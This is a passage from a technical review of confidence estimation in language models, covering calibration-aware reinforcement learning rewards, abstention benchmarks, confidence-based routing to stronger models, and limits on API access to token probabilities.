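| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| The same size, trained on reasoning traces | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| The same size, with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
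| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

In the Qwen models, nearly all of this change came with supervised training on reasoning traces, although Tu and colleagues present it as a drawback of RLVR. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been through reinforcement learning, so the models may have copied its tendency to always answer. The reinforcement-learning stage had little effect, and at 32B it slightly reduced ECE.

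DeepSeek-R1 also attempted more questions than DeepSeek-V3, but its stated confidence was better calibrated. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average stated confidence was about 0.77 for V3 and 0.66 for R1, even though R1 was more accurate. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always make stated confidence less reliable.

Extra attempts can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 240 right. After training it attempts all 1,000 and gets 40 of the additional 400 right. Its score rises from 24% to 28%, but its wrong answers double from 360 to 720.

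Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether language models abstain from answering more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. They also removed necessary information from existing mathematics and science problems. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

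On questions where they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the instruction-following models they were made from. Both had learned to reason from written traces, so this comparison doesn't isolate RLVR either. A better test used the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. At both 8 and 70 billion parameters, abstention mostly improved during supervised and preference training, then worsened after RLVR. This is the clearest evidence in either study that RLVR itself reduces abstention.

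Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. This improved its accuracy on answerable mathematics and science problems, but its abstention stayed the same or became worse. Its reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but its final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

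A model can therefore stop abstaining without losing the information that would justify abstaining. Neither Tu's nor Kirichenko's team tested whether token probabilities were lower on the questions where the models should have abstained. If they were, a developer could still withhold those answers by setting a probability threshold. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when to abstain improved the models' behaviour, which is hard to explain if training had entirely removed their ability to abstain.

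### Rewarding calibrated statements

If a correctness reward encourages overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to reward calibration as well. Damani and colleagues do this in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and earns

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

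Some other calibration penalties would encourage deliberate errors. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, would earn 0. RLCR avoids this because its penalty cannot exceed 1.

In Damani and colleagues' tests, replacing ordinary RLVR with RLCR lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics. Accuracy was only slightly lower, at 62.1% instead of 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% instead of 72.9% on mathematics. A version of RLCR that began with training on examples of uncertainty analysis had an ECE of 0.08 on mathematics, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary RLVR. The reward mattered much more than the prompt, since asking the ordinary RLVR model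 to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In the same results, ordinary RLVR harmed calibration only on subjects it was not trained on. Compared with the base model, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence on the subjects it was trained on, from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA and from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics. On other subjects, it raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. This fits the idea that gains in confidence generalize more widely than gains in ability.

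### Separate objectives for answers and confidence

Other teams found a larger loss of accuracy. On AIME24, Ma, Wen and colleagues measured 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO, though that difference is about two of 30 problems. Over all five sets, accuracy was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with GRPO when both models had to state their confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH was 28.8% with RLCR and 36.3% with GRPO.

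Their explanation is that, in an overconfident model, training for accuracy raises average confidence while training for calibration lowers it. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more probable raises the average. But the proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, although training changes that accuracy. Suppose confidence is 0.9 on right responses and 0.8 on wrong ones. At a solve rate of 0.5, average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If the solve rate rises to 0.6, average confidence rises to 0.86 but is only 0.26 too high, so better accuracy has improved calibration. If the penalty is squared error and the target moves with accuracy, the two objectives never conflict under the proof's other assumptions.

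Decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO) may still help by giving clearer feedback. The reward for correctness updates only the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward updates only the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated confidence is halfway between the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the average result of its group, which makes it less noisy than the attempt's result alone. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one.

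However, DCPO penalises the absolute difference between confidence and target, and stating the true probability of being correct doesn't always minimise that penalty. In this example, a model that couldn't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones would minimise its expected penalty by stating 0.875 every time, although its solve rate is 0.75. The paper's proof that the method gives calibrated confidence assumes a different kind of penalty.

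DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 over the five sets. Ma, Wen and colleagues compare this ECE with 0.435, the ECE of the untrained model's stated confidence. The GRPO model's stated confidence is a better baseline, with an ECE of 0.372. DCPO's accuracy matched the 60.4% that GRPO reached when it didn't have to state a confidence. By these figures, DCPO greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

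In a later study, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce DCPO's calibration gain. They trained Qwen3-8B three times with each method and tested it on seven sets of mathematics problems. DCPO again matched GRPO's accuracy (72.2% against 70.6%), but its ECE was higher (0.217 against 0.199). RLCR had an ECE of 0.159 and an accuracy of 68.2%. They allowed much longer responses than the earlier study and had every model analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, so either difference could explain the result.

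RLCR and DCPO train the confidence a model states in writing, and neither sets a target for the probabilities of the answer's tokens. C²GSPG does, by including token-based confidence in the training objective. In tests by Ma, Wen and colleagues, token probabilities ranked answers noticeably better after C²GSPG than after GRPO, with an AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.749. Most of the overconfidence remained, with ECE at 0.230 compared with 0.248 for GRPO. Accuracy was also lower, at 57.6% compared with 60.4%.

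### Trained confidence readouts

Calibration training doesn't remove the coarseness of stated confidence. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, DCPO gave its highest value to half of all the answers to programming problems. Their own method, CREDO, reads confidence from token probabilities, using two special tokens that mean high and low. After the model has written its answer and an analysis of its uncertainty, the confidence is

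$$q=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}$$

CREDO trains $q$ directly towards the same kind of target as in DCPO, using a squared-error penalty, and gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differs most from $q$, such as confident errors. It is a form of generation confidence, but its two tokens are used only to express the estimate, much like "True" in the self-verification method of Kadavath and colleagues. CREDO needs labelled problems and access to the training process.

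The table compares mathematics results from single training runs with the same random seed. GRPO, RLCR and DCPO use stated confidence. The separate predictor is a small component added to an ordinary GRPO model. It learns to predict whether each response is right, without affecting how the model learns to answer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.0 | 0.474 | 0.640 |
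| GRPO | 71.7 | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2 | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5 | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| GRPO with a separate predictor | 70.2 | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3 | 0.094 | 0.933 |

CREDO did best on all three measures, but the separate predictor came close on calibration. Most of the calibration improvement can therefore be achieved without changing how the model learns to answer. The result also shows that a model trained only for correctness still has a good deal of information about whether its response is right, even if it doesn't report that information accurately.

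Damani and colleagues trained a second language model to judge the RLVR model's responses. On mathematics it had an AUROC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.10, but on subjects outside its training its AUROC was only 0.55. Running it also adds a lot of computation. A linear probe on the RLVR model's own activations had an AUROC of 0.65 on mathematics and 0.53 on other subjects. A trained readout may therefore need new labels when the type of problem changes.

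A readout can also estimate success partway through a response. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) cut off each reasoning trace at several points and had the model answer immediately, several times at each point. They used the share of correct answers to measure how promising the trace was at that point, and trained a probe to predict this share from the model's activations. The model received an extra reward when the probe gave higher confidence at points with a high share than at points with a low share in the same trace.

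They tested this on a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Across five mathematics sets, accuracy averaged 61.8% and ECE averaged 0.091, compared with 62.1% and 0.130 for GRPO with a similar probe. ECE fell from 0.195 to 0.123 on AIME25, which is hard for this model, but rose from 0.045 to 0.070 on the easier AMC problems. On MATH-500, the probes for both models were underconfident. The extra reward therefore helped most on hard problems, where overconfidence was the main error.

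### Confidence as the reward

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a model's confidence to train its answers, whereas the methods above use correct answers to train confidence. Its method, Intuitor, follows GRPO but replaces the correctness reward with self-certainty, the score Kang and colleagues used to choose between responses. The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more probable. Intuitor doesn't check the answers, so it can use questions without known solutions.

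Like decoding methods that favour probable responses, such training can only improve accuracy if right responses to a problem tend to score higher than wrong ones. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same question, so a score that merely separates easy problems from hard ones gives no useful training signal. In Zenn and Geiping's study, sequence probability mostly did not separate right from wrong responses to the same problem. In Kang's tests, picking the response with the highest self-certainty was less accurate than a majority vote.

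Accuracy can rise at first and then fall while confidence keeps increasing. Suppose a model solves one problem in half of its attempts, with a self-certainty of 12 for correct responses and 10 for wrong ones. It solves a second problem in 95% of attempts, but its wrong responses to that problem have higher self-certainty than the correct ones. The table shows what happens if these scores stay fixed and each update multiplies every response's probability by $e^{s/2}$, where $s$ is its self-certainty, then rescales the probabilities for each problem to sum to 1.

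| Updates | Solve rate, first problem | Solve rate, second problem | Average solve rate | Average self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 11.7 |

The first update helps because the model quickly improves on the first problem, while confident errors on the second are still rare. Each later update makes those errors more common, until they outweigh the gain. A correctness reward would make the same errors less probable as soon as the model sampled them alongside right answers. Average self-certainty keeps rising even as performance declines, so a developer who trains on confidence needs some problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

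## Tests of decisions based on confidence

Most of the studies above measure how well confidence predicts a right answer. Using confidence to make decisions is a stricter test, because it has to work better than a simpler rule that uses the same amount of compute, such as choosing problems at random or always using the method that needs more compute. A score can predict failure well and still not pass this test, for example if the problems it flags go to a stronger model that also fails on them.

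### Difficulty for other models

Bao and colleagues tested whether one model's confidence indicates how hard a problem is for models in general. They measured difficulty as the share of reference models that fail the problem, excluding the model whose confidence they were testing. They used 500 problems from each of two competition mathematics datasets, HARP and E2H-AMC.

The model gives one answer to each of seven rewordings of a problem, and instability is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that don't match. Entropy is computed over the final answers from seven responses to the original wording. Token scores are averaged over a whole response. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with difficulty. Higher values of every signal should indicate harder problems, so a higher correlation is always better.

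| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC | HARP, solved problems only | E2H-AMC, solved problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability under rewording | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.423 | 0.550 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.509 | 0.508 | 0.398 | 0.476 |
| Response length | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.481 | 0.588 |
| Stated difficulty | 0.466 | 0.390 | – | – |
| Stated uncertainty, as a number | 0.386 | 0.293 | – | – |
| Average token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 | 0.150 | 0.133 |
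| Average probability of the top token | 0.215 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Average gap between the top two tokens | 0.196 | 0.213 | – | – |

All three token scores did worse than every other signal. The averages cover different numbers of models, which doesn't explain the result, because token entropy's average correlation was even lower on the four models per set with complete data, at 0.20 on HARP and 0.23 on E2H-AMC. Instability has the advantage of using seven responses, but averaging token entropy over the same seven raised its correlation only to 0.29 on HARP and 0.28 on E2H-AMC. Response length did about twice as well, and it needs only one response and no access to probabilities.

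A likely reason is that averaging over a whole response hides the few uncertain steps in a long solution. Bao and colleagues did not test scores over short windows of text, such as those in DeepConf, so these might still do better.

The results for solved problems matter because a model can solve a problem that most others fail. On solved problems, instability, sampled answers and length still tracked difficulty, while token entropy hardly did. On problems the model got wrong, every signal tracked difficulty only weakly, with average correlations of 0.14 to 0.21. A system might gain from passing these failed problems to another model, but the signals did little to predict whether other models would succeed.

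Outside mathematics, instability correlated positively with difficulty in all nine combinations of model and task (0.24 to 0.48). The correlation between token entropy and difficulty changed sign in several of the tests on logic and reading comprehension.

A problem's measured difficulty depends on which models are in the reference group. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, the median correlation between the two groups' difficulty rankings was 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. The noise in these rankings lowers the correlation for every signal, so it can't explain why token entropy did worse than the other signals.

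One example is an easy problem that Qwen3-8B got wrong although its answers were stable. The problem gives √(x+2) = 2 and asks for (x+2)². Qwen3-8B was the only one of the eight reference models to fail it. It chose option D for the original wording and all seven rewordings, but the right option was B. Its instability was therefore zero, and a system that forwards only unstable problems would have kept the wrong answer.

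However, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer, B, to all seven rewordings. It could solve the problem reliably and got one version wrong, so the example doesn't show a model repeating the same mistake. A vote over the rewordings would have corrected the error.

### Passing problems to a stronger model

Bao and colleagues sorted 200 E2H-AMC problems into four difficulty bands to see where a stronger model helps. They compared GPT-5.4's accuracy with the average accuracy of two weaker models, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4-14B. The table converts these accuracies into numbers of problems solved.

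| Band | Problems | Weaker models right | GPT-5.4 right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 0 | 11 | +11 |
| Hard | 35 | 8 | 24 | +16 |
| Easy | 37 | 22.5 | 34 | +11.5 |
| Easiest | 95 | 95 | 89 | −6 |

Suppose a firm can send at most 35 problems to GPT-5.4. It gains about 12 right answers if it starts with the hardest problems, but 16 if it sends the second band. Without that limit, it gets 164 of the 200 problems right by sending everything except the easiest band, compared with 158 if GPT-5.4 answers them all and 125.5 if the weaker models do.

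A real system could not be expected to do this well, because the band each problem belongs to would be unknown. The bands also seem to reflect the weaker models' own results, since those models solved none of the hardest problems and all of the easiest. Passing on a problem from the easiest band could therefore only do harm.

The bands sort problems by difficulty, not confidence. But even if a model's confidence tracked difficulty perfectly, low confidence would not mean that a stronger model will help, because GPT-5.4 failed on 22 of the 33 hardest problems. Those problems were still worth passing to GPT-5.4 if the budget allowed, since the gain per problem was slightly larger than in the easy band (0.33 against 0.31). The pattern was similar on 200 MMLU questions, with gains of 7 on the 15 hardest, 11.5 on the next 15 and 19.5 on the next 49, and a loss of 2 on the 121 easiest.

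Based on these figures, Bao and colleagues devised a rule that sends a problem to the stronger model only if the weaker model's answers are moderately unstable. They tested it with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B as weaker models and GPT-5.5 as the stronger one, on 70 questions from each of four datasets. For each dataset, they used 30 other questions to set the rule's two thresholds. In this test, the seven versions of a question differed only in the instructions around it, such as "answer efficiently" or "solve step by step".

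Each rival rule used response length, average token entropy, a single threshold on instability, or random choice. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the new rule and of the best rival in each setting.

| Weaker model and target share passed on | Moderate instability | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 10% | 81.1 | 80.8 (random) |
| Qwen3-8B, 20% | 82.1 | 81.9 (random) |
| Phi-4-14B, 10% | 71.1 | 70.4 (length) |
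| Phi-4-14B, 20% | 76.4 | 72.1 (random) |

Of the alternatives, random choice did best in three of the four settings and response length did best in the other. In this test, then, a developer who used token entropy to decide which questions to pass on would have done no better than one who picked them at random or by length.

The new rule had a clear advantage only in the last setting. There it passed 38 of the 280 questions to the stronger model and gained 26 right answers, while random choice gained about 14 with a larger budget. In the other three settings, its lead over the best rival was at most two questions. It also requires the weaker model to answer every question seven times, and the accuracy figures don't account for that computation.

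A wider version of the rule did about as well as random choice. It passed on about a third of the questions and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 67.1% to 75.7% for Phi-4-14B. Based on the gains from random choice at the smaller budgets, passing on a random third would have given about 83.3% and 75.2%.

A system could also use confidence to choose how a model reasons, without changing the model. Bao and colleagues had each weaker model write an ordinary step-by-step solution. They then used a rule based on token entropy, the gap between the top two tokens and response length to decide whether to keep the solution, have the model revise it, or start again by splitting the problem into parts. On 1,200 test questions, Qwen3-8B got 85.6% right with this rule and used an average of 6,121 tokens, compared with 85.8% and 4,143 tokens when the first solution was always kept.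 Phi-4-14B also did slightly worse with the rule (72.8% against 72.9%) and used 80% more tokens.

### Monitoring a workflow with corrupted data

Custers and Aslansefat used token probabilities to monitor a longer task. Four agents running on the same small language model prepared insurance data, built a model to predict claims, reviewed the work and explained it. The monitor converted each agent's length-normalised probability into a chance of success and combined these into one score for the workflow. The researchers ran the workflow 10 times on the original data and once on each of 20 altered versions, with changes such as missing values, noise or different relationships between variables.

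| Model | Workflow score, original data | Workflow score, altered data | Prediction error, original data | Prediction error, altered data | Problems detected by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.735 | 0.734 | 0.886 | 1.066 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.557 | 0.884 | 1.073 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.601 | 0.583 | 0.867 | 1.016 | 90% |

The average score hardly changed, although prediction errors rose by 17% to 21%. Some alterations were mild, such as adding 5% more rows, so a large average change was unlikely. But even after the researchers added heavy noise to the claims data, Qwen2.5's score was 0.607, slightly above its average on the original data.

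Token probabilities measure how predictable the agents' text was, and an agent can write very predictable code for a corrupted dataset. The agents' written reviews were more useful, at least with Qwen2.5. Llama 2 had the highest confidence and detected the fewest problems. The confidence score fell from 87% when all agents ran at a low sampling temperature to 43% when one ran at a high temperature, so it was more sensitive to temperature than to whether the agents' data were sound.

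### An audit of a model on consumer devices

Many applications give developers no token probabilities. In August 2026, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*) audited Apple's language model for app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. Its programming interface returns only text, so they compared the signals that a developer could still get.

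Three of these need only one response: the model's stated confidence, the balance of hedging and checking words in its reasoning, and response length. The fourth is agreement among five samples. The table gives AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers.

| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging and checking words | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
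| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The model's stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting whether its answer was correct, because it averaged about 99% for both right and wrong answers. Answer length helped somewhat on school mathematics but not on trivia, perhaps because trivia answers are short even when the questions are hard. Hedging words added no information beyond length. Only repeated sampling worked on both tasks, but it required five times as much generation on a device with limited battery power.

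In the audit, Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging and stated confidence. They applied it to 3,019 short answers that the model had given with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which only 858 were right. The classifier's AUROC was 0.55, and a more flexible version reached 0.57. The audit did not test whether users notice errors.

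Pandey and colleagues describe right and wrong answers as indistinguishable on the surface. The 95% interval for the first classifier was 0.525 to 0.571, which suggests a difference, but one too small to be of practical use. They also write that this model's errors were harder to detect than those of three other small models, but Gemma-3-4B's figure was slightly lower, at 0.542. The classifier had no knowledge of the subject, while a user who knows something about it may recognise a wrong answer from its content.

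Abstaining when the five samples disagreed removed 54 of the model's 59 errors on 103 factual questions, but also 20 of its 44 right answers. The model answered the remaining 29 questions, 24 of them correctly. With the scoring rule described earlier, in which a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4, the total would rise from −192 to 4. If errors lost no points, the total would fall from 44 to 24.

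The rule also helped with questions that rest on a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. The model confidently answered 57 of 76 such questions without the rule and 2 with it. Invented answers tend to differ from one sample to the next, so checking whether samples agree can expose them. The interface doesn't return token probabilities, so nobody outside Apple can check whether they would have served the same purpose with a single response.

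### Predicting success before an attempt

If a failed attempt has serious consequences, an estimate is most useful before the attempt starts. Probes can provide one if a developer has access to the model's activations, but with a closed model the only direct way to get one is to ask the model.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Claude, GPT and Llama models to estimate, before trying, their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its estimate. All the models were overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and more capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked the tasks better than earlier ones, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

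A second experiment tested whether the estimates led to good decisions. The researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for working code and lost $1 for a failure. It could see the results of its earlier contracts, and the instructions told it to learn from them. Half of the tasks were ones the model could solve, so accepting or declining every contract gave an expected profit of zero. The expected profit per contract is

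$$\tfrac12\,(a_+-a_-)$$

where $a_+$ is the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts and $a_-$ is the share of unsolvable ones.

An overconfident model can therefore earn less than its ranking of tasks would allow. Suppose a model's estimates have an AUROC of 0.74 and are normally distributed, both for tasks it can solve and for tasks it can't. If it is so overconfident that it accepts 93% of contracts, it earns about 5 cents per contract. If it accepts only the half with the highest estimates, it earns about 17 cents.

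In an experiment where models chose whether to accept contracts to solve tasks, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost no profit. None of the models lowered its average estimate of its chance of success to 50%, even though it could not solve half of the tasks. The models' decisions were close to rational given their estimates, so the poor results came from inaccurate estimates.

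Barkan and colleagues chose tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed. A model could do well just by identifying tasks that are hard for every model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can identify its own particular strengths.

Models' estimates did not reliably improve as they worked through a task. In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-Bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every command they ran. Only four ranked the problems significantly better after submitting an answer than after the first command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve, so the ranking improved at first. Their confidence on the problems they failed rose more slowly, and this later made the ranking worse than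 at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may behave differently.

### Choosing when to spend more computation

A system can also use an advance estimate to decide how much computation to use on a problem. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-OSS-120B on 4,181 competition problems in four ways, from one direct attempt to a long discussion among several copies of the model. They also asked the model to estimate its chance of solving each problem in one direct attempt. If the estimate was at least 70%, the system kept the direct answer. Otherwise it used self-correction, in which the model repeatedly checks and repairs its own work. The table shows results on 423 test problems.

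| Method | Solved (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3 | 18,200 |
| Self-correction if confidence is below 70% | 78.0 | 45,000 |
| Always self-correction | 78.5 | 47,600 |
| The model picks a method from the problem text | 73.8 | 71,300 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9 | 401,900 |
| Discussion among several agents | 88.9 | 622,100 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the confidence rule used fewer tokens than letting the model pick a method. It also solved more of the test problems, but the 95% intervals overlapped, so they don't claim a higher solve rate. Compared with the simpler approach of always using self-correction, the rule used only 5% fewer tokens and solved two fewer problems. A random mixture of direct attempts and self-correction that used the same average number of tokens would have solved about 76.5% of the problems, so the confidence estimates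 raised the solve rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

The gain was small even though the confidence estimates were good at predicting whether the direct attempt would succeed (AUROC 0.859). When the model was at least 80% confident, the direct attempt was right 97% of the time. Self-correction probably uses few tokens on such problems because there is usually nothing to correct, so skipping it saves little.

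GPT-OSS-120B's own estimates also predicted its success better than other sources did. The difficulty ratings supplied with the problems had an AUROC of 0.773, and predictions by Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.768. GPT-OSS-120B may have had some knowledge of its own abilities, or it may have been a better judge of mathematics than the other two models. It may also have begun to solve the problems before giving an estimate, since 72 of its responses reached the token limit without an estimate. The system used self-correction in those cases, and its AUROC excludes them.

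Seeing the answer made little difference. When the model judged its own direct answer without the reasoning behind it, the AUROC was 0.885, though this figure comes from nearly all 4,181 problems and so isn't directly comparable. On two sets of biology questions, the same kind of judgement had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.61. Gemma-4-31B reached 0.86 and 0.73 on the same questions, so the failure was specific to one model in one subject, and a developer could not have predicted it from the mathematics results.

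Low confidence did not show which of the more expensive methods would work. Among the 29 test problems with the lowest estimates (below 20%), the direct attempt still solved 14%. The cheapest method that worked was self-correction for 28% of the problems, the planner team for 24% and the discussion for 10%. Nothing worked for the remaining 24%. Over all the problems, the confidence score was good at predicting whether any of the more expensive methods would help, but much worse at predicting which problems needed a particular method. This agrees with the difficulty bands of Bao and colleagues, in which the strong model failed on most of the hardest problems.

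### Access to token probabilities

None of the tests by Pandey, Barkan or Yang used token probabilities. Outside researchers can't use them with many of the strongest commercial models, because the companies don't provide them.

Anthropic lets developers call Claude through software written for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for log-probabilities through this route as "Ignored" and the matching response field as "Always empty". The responses also leave out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of the reasoning, but a score computed from the summary would not measure Claude's confidence when it generated the original reasoning.

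*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 as a way to see the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. A year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why they were missing from the newest models, though they still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that Google no longer returns them for any Gemini 3 model and that this is intended.

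OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. In March 2026, users in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that they could get log-probabilities for the visible text of GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The requests they posted had reasoning switched off, which is the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. For some other GPT-5 models, one user quoted an error message saying that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

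Even with reasoning off, access to token probabilities was unreliable. Several of these models returned the probability of the chosen token but gave an error when users asked for two or more alternatives, although one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. Without the alternatives, a developer can compute sequence probability but not token entropy or DeepConf's score. Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, wanted to use the probabilities as a confidence signal when sorting items into categories, but they came back empty whenever the request required the answer in a fixed data format, as many automated systems do.

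These posts cover neither GPT-6 nor Gemini 4, so access to the newest models may differ. But the evidence suggests that two restrictions affect how far the research applies.

If a company released only the probabilities of the visible answer, they would cover the least informative part of the response, because the model has usually settled on a result during its reasoning. Methods that look for weak points in the reasoning, such as DeepConf, need probabilities for the hidden text. Switching reasoning off makes the whole response visible but also changes the solve rate, so the measured confidence is an estimate for a weaker version of the model.

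The second restriction is that most evidence on generation confidence comes from small open models, whose probabilities anyone can record. The main exception is the DeepConf study, whose filter helped its largest model on some tests and harmed it on others. Plaut and colleagues found that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in more accurate chat models, but they tested only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. Confidence may therefore work better or worse in the models that most people use than in the small ones.

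Developers of closed models can run these tests, but their customers have to use other signals, such as response length, which is usually available. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible API reports the number of tokens in each response but returns only one response per request, so measuring answer agreement takes a separate request for every sample.
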